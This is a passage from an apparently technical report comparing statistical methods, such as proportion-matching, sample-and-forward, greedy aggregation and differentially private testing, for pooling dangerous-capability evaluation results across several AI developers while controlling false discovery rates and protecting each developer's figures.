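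Each developer then has its own cut-off τ_i, the largest solution of F_i(τ_i) = βτ_i. Suppose real capabilities shift the test statistic by four standard errors at A, three at B and two at C, instead of three everywhere. The cut-offs are then 0.022, 0.018 and 0.007, so A would flag a p-value of 0.01 and C would not. The method therefore no longer gives equal responses to equal evidence, which was the remaining argument for it.

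The table compares this case with the reverse, where A's capabilities are faint and C's are clear. The results assume correct null shares and independent tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure runs at level 0.1, either on one pooled list or on separate lists.

| | A faint, C clear: true flags | False flags | Joint FDR | A clear, C faint: true flags | False flags | Joint FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
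| Pooled BH | 52.7 | 4.5 | 7.9% | 52.7 | 4.5 | 7.9% |
| Proportion-matching | 50.7 | 3.1 | 5.7% | 50.7 | 5.4 | 9.6% |
| Separate BH | 49.6 | 3.4 | 6.4% | 55.7 | 4.4 | 7.3% |

Proportion-matching does slightly better than separate analyses when A's rare capabilities are also faint, and much worse when they are clear. The first case seems more likely for AI models, since a model that exceeds few thresholds probably exceeds them narrowly. But the advantage in that case is only about one capability out of 70.

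The joint false discovery rate (FDR) stays within limits in both cases, and the reason is simple. At the cut-off τ_i, developer i's own FDR is

r_i τ_i / (r_i τ_i + (1 − r_i) β τ_i) = r_i α_i,

so the curve F_i cancels out, and the developers' own rates are still 16.8%, 5.0% and 2.2%. The joint FDR is an average of these, weighted by the number of flags. It can exceed the 10% target only if A raises more than about 42% of the flags, for example because the capabilities at B and C are too faint to detect.

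### What the robustness theorems guarantee

Pournaderi and Xiang prove more general bounds, which turn out to be much weaker. One of them measures how much the null shares differ:

Δ = Σ q_i |r_i − r|,

where q_i is developer i's share of all tests and r is the pooled null share. If the developers estimate their null shares correctly, the FDR in the limit of many tests is at most

rα + Δ (V + R)/(R − Δ)²,

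provided that Δ is smaller than R. Here R = τ/α and V = rτ, where τ is the average cut-off. They are the proportions of tests that would be flagged, and falsely flagged, if every developer had the pooled null share.

For A, B and C, the pooled null share is 0.794, and

Δ = 0.588 × 0.106 + 0.294 × 0.094 + 0.118 × 0.294 = 0.125.

With a shift of three standard errors everywhere, R is 0.183 and the bound is about 7, the useless figure mentioned earlier. Clearer capabilities wouldn't make the bound useful, because F_i never exceeds 1. No cut-off can therefore exceed 1/β = 0.0224, so R is at most 0.224 and the bound adds at least 3 to the FDR.

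With the same F everywhere, the FDR in this example is 7.9%, so the loose bound does not mean that the method fails. The bound is this loose partly because the proof replaces the cut-offs, which are about 0.02 here, with 1.

A second bound measures differences in how clearly the capabilities stand out. Let δ_i be the largest gap between F_i and the average curve over the range of the developers' cut-offs, and let L be the steepest slope of the average curve in that range. If β is greater than L, the bound has the same form as before, with the pooled cut-off in place of the average one and Δ replaced by

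Δ′ = Σ q_i (r_i + β(1 − r_i)) δ_i / (β − L).

When all the curves are the same, Δ′ is zero and the bound is exactly 7.9%. Pournaderi and Xiang let the reader use the smaller of the two bounds, but in both cases in the table even that is about 1.2, while the FDR is below 10%. Their corresponding theorem on power is more informative, guaranteeing that the three developers find at least about 43% of the real capabilities. The formulas predict 72%.

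The simulations cover an easy case and a hard one. In the 50-site experiment from their first paper, Pournaderi and Xiang increased the average shift from about two standard errors at the first site to three at the last. The last site also had the most tests and the highest share of real effects, so the site with the clearest effects dominated the results. They concluded that the method was robust.

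In the five-site experiment where Pournaderi and Xiang preferred separate BH, the average shift rose from 1.25 to 6.25 standard errors as the share of real effects fell. This is the unfavourable pattern, in which effects are clear where they are rare. The paper's text reports no error rates, but the formulas show why separate BH did better. With correct null shares and many tests, proportion-matching would find about 68% of the real effects with an FDR of 23%, above the target of 20%. Separate analyses would find about 78% with an FDR of 20%, and pooled BH would find 74%. Proportion-matching stayed close to pooled BH in a further experiment with other strengths and distributions, but this is a modest result if separate analyses can outperform both.

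(A newer method from Pournaderi, which sends counts of p-values in short intervals, controls the FDR for any null shares and any strength of signal.)

### Thresholds with different meanings

Moving a threshold changes the share of null hypotheses that are true and the strength of the signals. Consider a model that solves 40% of tasks, tested on 20 of them with a p-value cut-off of 0.05. If the threshold is 20%, the developer flags the capability 58% of the time. If the threshold is 35%, the developer flags it only 6% of the time. At a threshold of 50%, the null hypothesis is true, and any flag would be a false positive.

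Suppose two developers have equally capable models and run the same 100 tests, but one sets lower thresholds. Its model exceeds 30 thresholds, and the other developer's model exceeds ten. At a joint level of 0.1, the developer with lower thresholds gets a local level of 0.069 and an FDR of 4.8% on its own flags. The other gets a local level of 0.182 and an FDR of 16.4%. Anyone comparing their null shares would conclude that the model with lower thresholds was much more dangerous, even though only the thresholds differ.

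According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers base their thresholds on the performance of human experts, some on results from realistic threat simulations, and some on expert judgement with a safety margin. Even baselines of the same kind can be hard to compare. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to the six chemical and biological results in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, and the model beat the experts on three of the tests. On the virology test, however, the experts had to find every correct choice, while Gemini had to pick only one, so a threshold based on the experts' scores would be too low for Gemini's easier version.

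### What counts as one test

Proportion-matching counts every test as one test, whether it is a quiz or a simulated attack. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, distinguishes three kinds: comparisons with earlier models on general benchmarks, tests of one skill that experts consider a bottleneck, and simulations of a large part of a threat scenario.

Suppose developer D has 100 quizzes that all test variants of one virology skill, and developer E has five agent tasks that each take a week. E's model truly exceeds the threshold on two of the tasks. One of those two gives a p-value of 0.01, and the other four tasks give large p-values. If E ran BH alone at level 0.1, it would flag the task with the 0.01 p-value, because a lone flag requires a p-value of 0.02 or less.

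Under proportion-matching, whether E flags the capability depends on D's quizzes, even if both companies know their null shares exactly. If D's model lacks the virology skill, 103 of the 105 null hypotheses are true. E's local level falls to 0.005, a lone flag needs a p-value of about 0.001, and E misses the capability. (D's own level would be 1, the failure described earlier.) If D's model has the skill, only three of the 105 are true, E's local level rises to 0.21, and a p-value of 0.04 would be enough for a lone flag.

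In the second case, the joint FDR is also almost uninformative about E. If D flags all 100 quizzes correctly and E flags all five week-long tasks wrongly, fewer than 5% of the joint list's flags are false, even though all of E's are.

The problem largely disappears if D counts its virology skill as one test. If E flags only one task, that task's p-value must then be at most 0.017 if D's model lacks the skill and 0.024 if it has it, so E flags its task either way. But there is no natural way to divide questions into tests. A developer could reasonably treat OpenAI's 322 virology questions as one large test or as 16 tests of about 20 questions each. A large test is more likely to detect a modest capability, while small ones might show which parts of virology the model is good at. The number of tests can therefore be misleading even if nobody pads a battery on purpose.

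Outsiders may not be able to tell what a developer's test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about bioweapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the test mostly required models to recall facts or to reason and plan.

### Should different groups of tests be pooled at all?

Statisticians have debated this question for other kinds of data. Efron gives a formula that connects the two approaches. The FDR within group A is the combined FDR multiplied by

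(A's share of the true null hypotheses at or below the cut-off) / (A's share of all results at or below the cut-off).

In the original three-developer example, A has 180 of the 270 true null hypotheses, so it should produce 67% of the false flags, but it produces only 32% of all flags. Dividing the first share by the second gives about 2.1, and A's own FDR is higher than the combined FDR by the same factor (16.8% compared with 7.9%). A combined rate describes a group well only when this ratio is close to 1.

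Efron also shows how pooling can make a systematic shift look like a discovery. Most of the 198 locations flagged in the combined analysis of the brain scans came from one region, where values were higher across the whole range, not only at the top. That might have been a real difference between the children or a bias in the scanner. Efron analysed 1,956 locations from that region separately, comparing each with what was typical there, and found nothing significant. An AI developer whose testing software raises all of its scores could similarly account for most of the results flagged in a pooled analysis.

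Cai and Sun (2009), in *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, argue that pooling makes sense only if results from true null hypotheses have the same distribution in every group. In their extreme example, one group's null distribution is the other's alternative distribution, so nobody can interpret a result without knowing its group. Converting scores to p-values is meant to remove such differences but does so only for models exactly at their thresholds.

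Cai and Sun's main result is that both pooled and separate analyses waste information. Pooling ignores the source of each result, while separate analyses impose the same error rate on every group for no good reason. Their alternative has three steps:

1. For each result, estimate the probability that its null hypothesis is true, using only data from its own group.
2. Put these probabilities from all groups in one list, from lowest to highest.
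3. Flag as many results as possible from the top of the list while the average probability stays at or below α.

When the distributions are known, no other procedure with the same overall FDR leaves a smaller share of real effects among the unflagged results. In Cai and Sun's simulations, this approach always beat both pooled and separate analysis, neither of which was consistently better than the other. *Group Competition Test* (2025) develops grouped methods that work without p-values. Its simulations also showed that grouped methods can be more powerful when the groups differ, but that pooling may be better when they are alike.

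For A, B and C the gain would be small. With a shift of three standard errors everywhere, Cai and Sun's approach would find 59.4 real capabilities, compared with 57.3 for the common cut-off at the same 4.9 false flags. At the 4.3 false flags of the separate analyses, it would find 58.4, the same number as those analyses find. So separate analyses are already close to the best possible in this example.

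The approach also requires each developer to estimate the distribution of its results. Cai and Sun used groups of 1,000 to 5,000 tests in their main simulations, and Efron thinks a fully separate analysis may be impractical for a group with fewer than a few hundred. C has only 40. For small groups, Efron starts with the combined estimate and adjusts it using the formula above. In a simulation where the group held about 50 of 5,000 results, this estimate was only 1.6 times as variable as the combined one, while an estimate from the group alone was about ten times as variable. The method assumes that results from true null hypotheses have the same distribution in every group, which is doubtful for AI developers.

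### Which model, or any model?

So far, each null hypothesis has been about one model and one threshold. Similarly, in Pournaderi's example of a monitoring network, each null hypothesis states that a particular signal is absent at a particular site. A developer needs to test this kind of hypothesis when deciding whether to release its model, but a government might instead want to know whether any company's model can troubleshoot virology experiments yet.

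A joint list of flags is a poor way to identify which capabilities have appeared in at least one developer's models. Suppose three developers each correctly flag the same nine capabilities, and each wrongly flags a different tenth capability that no model has. Three of the 30 flags are false, or 10%. But the flags cover only 12 distinct capabilities, and three of those are wrong, or 25%.

The list can also miss evidence that is spread across companies. If three developers run independent tests of the same capability and get p-values of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, none of them meets the common cut-off of 0.018. Fisher's method combines them to test the null hypothesis that no model has the capability. With P for the product of the three p-values, here 0.00048, the combined p-value is

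P × (1 − ln P + (ln P)²/2) = 0.018.

This is fairly good evidence that at least one model has the capability, though it doesn't show which.

The government may also want to know whether more than one model has the capability. A partial-conjunction test addresses this, with the null hypothesis that fewer than a given number of models have it. To test whether at least two of the three do, one can drop the smallest p-value and combine the other two, which gives a p-value of 0.047. To test whether all three do, one can use the largest p-value, 0.10.

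Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated multiple testing with quantized p-values under family-wise error control*, study a setting in which several institutions test the same hypotheses and each hypothesis is either true at all of them or false at all of them. They calculate how much power the tests lose when the institutions send only coarse reports. That setting would fit several laboratories testing one model better than it fits different companies' models, because one company's model may have a capability that another's lacks, and Dubey and Huo treat partial-conjunction questions as a separate problem.

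### What a common battery would have to fix

Combining results in this way makes sense only if the developers tested the same capability. They would need to agree on the skill and the related threat, the question format, the grading, and a threshold for the underlying ability. They would also need to agree on the number of tasks, what counts as one trial, the tools, the number of attempts, and the state of the safety filters. Each skill should count as one test, however many questions it has.

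Reed and colleagues suggest that companies use STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, as a checklist to make their reports more consistent. But companies can meet a reporting standard by describing their tests, even if those tests differ. All three reports that Reed and colleagues examined included versions of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but OpenAI had changed it from multiple choice to open-ended questions. OpenAI explained the change clearly, but the scores are still not comparable.

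Fisher's method assumes independent results, so the developers should not all use the same questions. It would be better for each to draw its own random sample from a large shared bank.

A common battery would do less for proportion-matching. Developers might agree on 20 or 30 skills, but a usable estimate of the null share takes hundreds of tests. Even with identical tests, some real capabilities would be easier to detect than others. On a test of 54 tasks with a threshold of 20%, a model with a true success rate of 40% is about 3.7 standard errors above the threshold, while one with a rate of 60% is 7.3 above it. A common battery would be more useful for testing whether a capability has appeared in any developer's model.

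## Methods that send a little more

Proportion-matching sends only two numbers, but one of them, an estimated null share, is the main source of the method's problems. Sending so little matters for battery-powered sensors, but AI companies could easily send a few dozen numbers if these gave a better guarantee.

### Counting small p-values

At level 0.1, the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure can use a cut-off of 0.02 only if at least 20% of all the p-values are at or below it. For the 340 tests of A, B and C, that is 68 p-values. To check this, a coordinator needs only one count from each developer. Pournaderi and Xiang built sample-and-forward on this idea:

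1. The developers agree on α and on a few checkpoints between 0 and α.
2. Each developer sends its number of tests and, for each checkpoint, how many of its p-values are at or below it.
3. The coordinator adds up the counts and finds the largest checkpoint t whose total S is at least mt/α, where m is the number of tests at all developers together. It sends back αS/m as the cut-off, or zero if no checkpoint passes.
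4. Each developer flags its p-values at or below the cut-off.

Suppose A, B and C use ten checkpoints, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10, and each real capability again shifts its test statistic by three standard errors. On average, about 63 p-values are at or below 0.02, fewer than the required 68, so that checkpoint fails. A, B and C report about 17, 23 and 15 p-values at or below 0.01, for a total of 55. This exceeds the required 34, so the cut-off is 0.1 × 55/340 = 0.016. The developers then find 56.4 of the 70 real capabilities on average, compared with 57.3 if they put all their p-values in one list.

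The cut-off αS/m is never below the checkpoint that passed, so at least S p-values are at or below it. The number of flags is therefore at least m/α times the cut-off, as in BH itself. Raising a p-value never raises the cut-off. From these two facts, Pournaderi and Xiang prove that the joint false discovery rate (FDR) is at most α times the pooled null share, for any number of tests and checkpoints. The proof requires only PRDS, the form of positive dependence under which BH is valid.

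No developer has to estimate its null share, so models well below their thresholds cause no problems for the method. If none of the three models had any of the capabilities, the joint FDR would be at most 10%, compared with about 27% for separate BH analyses.

The choice of checkpoints affects power but not validity. If A, B and C used only 0.05 and 0.10, they would flag nothing in a typical round, because the 0.05 checkpoint requires 170 p-values at or below it and they would have about 77. The ten checkpoints would still miss a single very strong result, because the lowest one requires 34 p-values. A better grid would put the checkpoints where one, two, four, eight and so on up to 256 p-values are enough. For 340 tests, these nine checkpoints run from 0.0003 to 0.075. The developers would find almost as many capabilities as before, and they could also detect a lone p-value of 0.0002.

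Pournaderi and Xiang simulated 100 sites with about three p-values each, at an FDR level of 0.2. With only three checkpoints, the method had nearly as much power as a joint analysis. Real effects made up about 30% of all tests, so the joint p-value cut-off was high and easy to meet. The method also controlled the FDR when neighbouring results had correlations of up to 0.9, although the two-sided p-values in that experiment may not satisfy PRDS.

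Developers don't need a coordinator if each sends its counts to all the others, because each can then compute the same cut-off itself. Pournaderi and Xiang also describe a version for networks in which each site communicates only with its neighbours.

Sample-and-forward still gives every developer the same cut-off, so it has the drawbacks described earlier, and about 15% of A's flags would be false. Separate analyses at level 0.1 would find slightly more capabilities but without the guarantee. Separate analyses at levels proportional to the developers' numbers of tests would have the guarantee but find only about 46 capabilities. Sending the extra counts recovers about ten of the capabilities that analyses at those proportional levels miss.

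### A different region for each developer

A common cut-off is not the most powerful rule when the developers' batteries differ. Pournaderi and Xiang work out the best rule in the limit of many tests. Let g_i(x) be the density of developer i's p-values at x, and r_i its null share. The best rule flags a p-value x wherever

g_i(x)/r_i > c,

with the same constant c for every developer. The left-hand side is one divided by the probability that the null hypothesis is true, given the p-value and the developer. The rule therefore flags the results least likely to be false, as Cai and Sun's approach does.

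Greedy aggregation approximates this rule without estimating any densities. Each developer divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width

L_i = ε/(q_i r̂_i),

where q_i is its share of all the tests, r̂_i is its estimated null share, and ε is a small number that everyone uses. If the estimates are right, every interval at every developer contains εm p-values from true null hypotheses on average. The fullest intervals are therefore the most promising ones, whichever developer they belong to. The coordinator accepts intervals from the fullest downwards. After M intervals, it estimates the share of false flags as Mεm divided by the number of p-values in those intervals, and it stops before this estimate exceeds α. Each developer flags the p-values in its accepted intervals.

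In the three-developer example with ε = α/√m, the setting in most of the simulations, each interval contains about 1.8 p-values from true null hypotheses. A's intervals are 0.010 wide, B's 0.026 and C's 0.092. With average counts and correct null shares, the coordinator accepts the lowest interval from each developer and then stops. The developers find 59.8 real capabilities with 5.5 false flags, slightly more of both than in the separate analyses. The error rates are also more even, at about 11% for A, 7% for B and 9% for C.

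The developers don't have to send every interval count. In the original version, each sends the count of its fullest interval, and sends another only after the coordinator accepts that one. Six counts would be enough here. Sending all the counts at once would take 144 counts for 340 tests, which is not much less data than the p-values themselves.

Overestimating the null share does much less harm here than in proportion-matching, because it only narrows the intervals. If A reported a null share of 1 instead of 0.9, its intervals would shrink from 0.0102 to 0.0092.

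Models well below their thresholds cause a different problem, because their p-values pile up near 1 and the original method accepts full intervals anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that on every test without a real capability, the model is two standard errors below the threshold. With average counts, the coordinator would accept three intervals near 1 as well as the three lowest ones. About half of the flags would then be false, and the false flags would fall on tests where the models did worst. Pournaderi's newer methods prevent this by restricting the intervals to the lower half of the range.

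The guarantee for greedy aggregation also holds only in the limit of many tests, and the FDR can be too high with fewer. The method uses the same counts to choose the intervals and to estimate how many of the flags in them are false, so intervals that are full by chance seem to contain more true discoveries than they do. Pournaderi illustrates this with six intervals that contain only true null hypotheses, ten each on average. The three fullest contain 36 p-values, but the method counts only 30 of them as false flags and the other six as true discoveries.

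In his simulations with up to 600 quiet sites, the FDR of greedy aggregation was between 0.21 and 0.26, above the target of 0.2, and the excess persisted in the larger networks. He proves that the selection bias in the interval counts is at most of order m^(−1/4) √(log m). This bound shrinks so slowly that 16 times as many tests reduce it by less than half. He does not claim that this bias explains the whole excess.

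### Synthetic p-values as a control group

Budgeted BONuS-GA, which Pournaderi proposed in September 2026, repairs greedy aggregation by adding p-values that are certain to be null. (BONuS stands for "bag of null statistics".) The procedure has five steps:

1. Each developer draws random numbers between 0 and 1, typically one for each real p-value, and mixes these synthetic p-values with the real ones.
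2. It divides the range from 0 to 0.5 into intervals. For each one, it sends the total count and the count of real p-values. It also sends the numbers of real and synthetic p-values above 0.5.
3. The coordinator ranks all the intervals by their total counts, which don't show which p-values are real. From the same information, it gives each developer a share α_i of the error level, with larger shares for developers whose p-values are more concentrated.
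4. It accepts as many intervals from the top of the ranking as possible, provided that each developer's estimated number of false flags is at most α_i times the number of real p-values in all the accepted intervals.
5. Each developer flags its real p-values in the accepted intervals.

The estimate in step 4 is

(real p-values above 0.5 + 1)/(synthetic p-values above 0.5) × (synthetic p-values in the accepted intervals + 1).

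The synthetic p-values act as a control group. If the mixing makes an interval look full by luck, any given synthetic p-value is as likely to have landed there as any given real null one. Selecting that interval therefore raises the estimate of false flags along with their actual number.

Pournaderi gives an example with three sites. Two have 500 tests each, with real effects in about 30% of them, and the third has 200 tests and no real effects. The overall false discovery rate level is 0.2, of which the first site's share is 0.098. The first three intervals the coordinator accepts contain 342 actual p-values, so the first site's limit is about 33 estimated false flags. Its estimate is 31.9, and the second site is also within its limit. A fourth interval would raise the second site's estimate to 38.6, above its limit of 33.5, so the coordinator stops at three. Of the 342 flags, 59 (17%) are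 false.

The procedure keeps the FDR at or below α for any number of tests, without requiring the true null shares. The proof requires p-values from true null hypotheses to be uniformly distributed and independent of each other and of the p-values from real effects. The theorem doesn't cover a model below its thresholds, though this would probably only make the procedure stricter, because the additional large p-values raise the estimate of false flags. It also doesn't cover a shared AI grader or shared questions. In simulations with correlations that faded with distance, the FDR stayed between 0.15 and 0.17 at a target of 0.2.

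Power was good when the important sites were large. The next table gives results from Pournaderi's simulations at a target of 0.2, in which two sites had real effects and 300 had none, with 20 tests at each of the 300. The table compares the method with BH run separately at each site, at a level proportional to the site's number of tests.

| Tests at each large site | Budgeted BONuS-GA: FDR | Power | Separate BH, proportional levels: power |
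|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 250 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The advantage nearly disappears at 250 tests, partly because every active site must add one to its synthetic count. In the three-developer example, the three developers' lowest intervals would together contain about 63 p-values, so a level of 0.1 permits 6.3 estimated false flags. The actual number of false flags would be about 4.4, but the developers' estimates would add up to 6.8. With average counts, at least one developer would therefore exceed its share no matter how the coordinator divided the level, and the developers could not keep all three intervals.

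Pournaderi also tries randomly splitting each site's tests in half, using one half to rank the intervals and the other to supply the counts. Combining ten such splits through e-BH gave a power of 0.64 and an FDR of 0.02 when the large sites had 250 tests. But the method found nothing in a simulation with heavy-tailed results and 500 tests per large site. Its proof also assumes that tests are assigned to sites at random, but companies don't choose their batteries that way.

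### Coarse reports on shared capabilities

If the developers test the same capabilities, they can send a rough version of each p-value. One bit is enough to show whether a p-value is below a fixed threshold, and three bits can show which of eight intervals it falls in. Dubey and Huo calculate how much this rounding reduces power when the aim is to control the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of raising any false flag.

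In the main example, two sites test the same hypotheses at a level of 0.05. For a single hypothesis, the best one-bit report indicates whether a site's p-value is below 0.224, and the coordinator raises a flag if both are (0.224² is about 0.05). This loses only 1.1% of the power available from the full p-values. With two hypotheses, the best one-bit reports lose 8.5%, two-bit reports with equal intervals lose 2.9%, and three-bit reports lose 0.8%. In general, the smallest possible loss shrinks with the square of the number of intervals. Each extra bit doubles that number, so it eventually divides the loss by about four.

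These percentages are relative to a low base, because the signals in the example are so weak that even the best test on full p-values detects them only about 16% of the time. The figures assume that the hypotheses are independent, and that the coordinator knows how p-values from real effects are distributed and uses the best possible rule to judge the hypotheses together. If it instead tests each of the two hypotheses separately with a Bonferroni correction, it loses about 45% of the power even with the full p-values.

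Dubey and Huo offer a simpler rule for cases where these assumptions fail. The coordinator treats each report as the highest p-value the report could represent, combines the reports on each hypothesis with Fisher's method, and computes the exact probability of a result at least this strong under the null hypothesis. It then applies a Bonferroni correction. The rule works under any dependence among the hypotheses, and p-values from models well below a threshold cause no difficulty. However, Fisher's method requires the reports on any one hypothesis to be independent across sites.

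The closest precedent in AI for this kind of pooling comes from medicine. The 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge tested AI models that outline brain tumours on scans. Hospitals ran the models locally and kept their images. Dubey and Huo reanalysed the published scores for 2,178 cases at 25 institutions. They compared one model with four others on three tumour regions, which gives 12 hypotheses. Each null hypothesis was that, at every institution, the first model had at most an even chance of beating its rival on a case. They calculated each institution's p-value with an exact binomial test on the number of cases the first model won.

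| Report from each institution | Null hypotheses rejected, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| One bit, threshold 0.803, all 25 must agree | 5 |
| One bit, threshold 0.5, counted | 8 |
| Two bits | 10 |
| Three bits | 11 |
| Full p-value | 12 |

Both reports are one bit long, but the coordinator uses them differently. If all institutions must agree, one weak result blocks a flag. With a threshold of 0.5, agreement from 20 out of 25 institutions is enough to raise one.

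The reanalysis shows that organisations can run the calculation on real AI test results, though Dubey and Huo chose the 12 comparisons after the challenge was over. A rejection means only that the model had an advantage at at least one institution. A separate partial-conjunction analysis found an advantage at four or more institutions for ten of the comparisons. Unlike AI companies, the hospitals also all tested the same models.

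The number of participants also differs. With 25 institutions, even one bit from each adds up to strong evidence. With three developers and a threshold of 0.5, the strongest possible outcome is three reports below 0.5, which happens by chance one time in eight. Three-bit reports with equal intervals do better, but their strongest outcome still has a probability of (1/8)³, or about 0.002. With more than 25 shared capabilities and an FWER of 0.05, Bonferroni would require a smaller probability, so the developers could never flag a capability.

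The developers could solve this by using eight unequal intervals, with most boundaries near zero. For example, if the first interval ended at 0.001, three reports in it would have a combined p-value of one in a billion. The rule remains valid as long as the developers fix the boundaries in advance. Dubey and Huo point out that a group that prefers to control the FDR can apply BH to the combined p-values if they are independent.

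### Which method suits small batteries?

For batteries of tens to hundreds of tests, sample-and-forward seems the best of these methods if the developers want one error rate for all their flags. It needs no estimate of the null share, and its guarantee does not depend on the number of tests. If PRDS may not hold, e-BH is safer, but it needs more tasks per test. Coarse reports are more useful for learning whether a capability has appeared in any company's model.

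| Method | Each developer sends | Guarantee | Dependence allowed | Suitability for tens to hundreds of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion-matching | Test count and estimated null share | Joint FDR, only in the limit of many tests | Correlations that fade with distance, in the limit | Poor: the estimated null share can reach 1 |
| Sample-and-forward | Test count and about ten counts of small p-values | Joint FDR at any size | PRDS | Good, with well-placed checkpoints |
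| Greedy aggregation | Test count and interval counts, one at a time or all together | Joint FDR, only in the limit of many tests | Correlations that fade with distance, in the limit | Doubtful: the FDR can exceed its target |
| Budgeted BONuS-GA | Two counts per interval and two counts above 0.5 | Joint FDR at any size | None among true null hypotheses | Valid, but likely to miss many capabilities |
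| Coarse p-value reports (simple rule) | One to three bits per shared capability | FWER at any size | Any between capabilities, none between developers | Good for a shared battery, if the intervals are fine near zero |
| e-BH | Test count and large e-values, or counts of them | Joint FDR at any size | Any | Good only if each test has about 50 tasks or more |

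## What the two numbers reveal, and whether they can be trusted

All the methods described so far leave the p-values with the companies that computed them, but this does not limit what others can work out from the numbers a company sends. Dubey and Huo state that they provide no formal privacy guarantee for their coarse reports and do not measure how much the reports leak. Pournaderi and Xiang justify proportion-matching by how few bits it sends, rather than by how well it protects privacy.

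### What the coordinator learns

In the three-developer example, A reports 200 tests and a null share of 0.9 to the coordinator. The coordinator can infer that A's model exceeds about 20 thresholds, but not which ones. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 13. If the coordinator knows that A used Storey's estimator with a cut at 0.5, it can also work out that exactly 90 of A's p-values are above 0.5.

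Successive rounds reveal more. Suppose A runs the same 200 tests on its next model and reports a null share of 0.7, so the number of exceeded thresholds has apparently risen from 20 to 60. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, the standard error of this change is about 18, so the rise is probably real. Competitors would like to know this before the model's release, which is one reason competition law may limit such exchanges.

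The other developers can also calculate the pooled null share, because they know α and receive β. It equals (β − 1/α)/(β − 1), which is 0.794 here. A developer that published its own false discovery rate (FDR) alongside its flags, as suggested earlier, would also reveal its own null share. A's FDR of 16.8% depends only on β and its null share, so anyone who knows β can work out that its null share is 0.9. If A said only that its FDR was below 20%, others would learn only that its null share was below 0.92.

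### Adding without revealing

The slope β depends only on two totals, 340 tests and 270 estimated true null hypotheses, so the coordinator doesn't need any developer's own figures. Pournaderi and Xiang note that the coordinator can broadcast these totals instead of β. Developers can compute them by secure summation, a protocol that reveals a sum but not the individual numbers in it.

In a simple version, each pair of developers privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 999. One adds it to its own figure, and the other subtracts it from its own. Each developer then adds or subtracts multiples of 1,000 until its result is between 0 and 999, and sends the result.

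| | True null hypotheses | A and B's number | A and C's number | B and C's number | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | +417 | +862 | – | 459 |
| B | 70 | −417 | – | +305 | 958 |
| C | 20 | – | −862 | −305 | 853 |

The three messages add up to 2,270, and the last three digits give the correct total of 270. Each random number cancels because one developer adds it and another subtracts it. To the coordinator, A's message was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, whatever A's real figure was. The developers can add up their test counts in the same way.

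Secure summation also works for the counts in sample-and-forward and in the counting version of e-BH. Proportion-matching therefore has little privacy advantage over them, although ten totals reveal more than two. Greedy aggregation is harder to protect because the coordinator has to know whose interval it is accepting. The synthetic p-values in Pournaderi's newer method are meant to keep the choice of intervals from biasing the error estimate, not to protect privacy.

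The totals can still reveal individual developers' figures. With two developers, each can subtract its own figures from the totals to find the other's. With three, A can work out that B and C together ran 140 tests and exceeded about 50 thresholds, and B and C could combine their figures to recover A's exactly. If C left the group and the others repeated the calculation with unchanged results, the drop in the totals would reveal C's figures. A better summation protocol would not prevent this, because the totals themselves contain the information.

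### Hiding one test or a whole result

Differential privacy addresses this problem by adding random noise to the answer. In the definition given by Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in a single record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set E of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

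When ε and δ are small, changing one record barely changes the probability of any output, so the output says little about that record.

Wang and colleagues use a variant with one parameter, μ. It requires that telling two neighbours apart be at least as hard as telling, from a single observation, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or μ. At μ = 1, an observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate can detect the changed record at most 26% of the time. A procedure can meet this standard by adding normal noise with standard deviation s/μ to its answer, where s, the sensitivity, is the most that one record can change the answer.

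The amount of noise needed to hide a record depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one test, changing its result changes the number of p-values above 0.5 by at most one, and so the estimated number of true null hypotheses by at most two. At μ = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 2 is enough to hide that result, and it adds little to A's sampling error of about 13. If all three developers add this much noise, β typically ends up between 43 and 47, and A's local level between 0.18 and 0.19.

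Repeated rounds weaken the protection, because the values of μ combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. After ten rounds at μ = 1, the combined value is 3.2. If a difference persisted through all ten rounds, the observer could detect it up to 94% of the time. To keep the combined value at 1, each developer would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 6.3 in each round, which is still acceptable.

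However, a developer probably cares more about hiding its overall result than the result of any single test. Changing 20 tests can move the estimate by 40, which is 20 times the standard deviation of the noise that hides one test. To hide A's whole result, the noise would have to cover every possible count from 0 to 200, which requires a standard deviation of 200 at μ = 1. The noisy total would then be 340 or more in about 36% of rounds, and the coordinator could not compute a usable β. This much noise might be small compared with the total from hundreds of developers, but not compared with the total from three.

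Most research on private multiple testing protects people rather than companies. Wang and colleagues give the example of genetic studies, where even the frequencies of gene variants can reveal that a particular person took part. They consider Storey's estimator far too sensitive for such data, because one person's record can affect every p-value and could in principle push them all across the cut. They replace its count of p-values above the cut with a smooth sum in which those just above the cut contribute almost nothing. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if it wanted to hide something that affects all its tests, such as a new elicitation method.

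*Differentially Private False Discovery Rate Control* (Dwork, Su and Zhang, 2018) proposed the first private procedure for controlling the FDR, based on Benjamini-Hochberg (BH). The procedure adds noise to the logarithms of the p-values, selects roughly the smallest, and repeats this until it has a short list. It then applies BH to the list and releases only the flagged results. The FDR can exceed its target by a small factor. *Adaptive False Discovery Rate Control with Privacy Guarantee* (Xia and Cai, 2023) removed this excess by adding noise differently, with a small loss of accuracy.

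Wang and colleagues transform each noisy p-value so that it remains valid, which lets them use the ordinary BH limits. *Gaussian Differentially Private e-values* (2026) extends this line of research to e-values.

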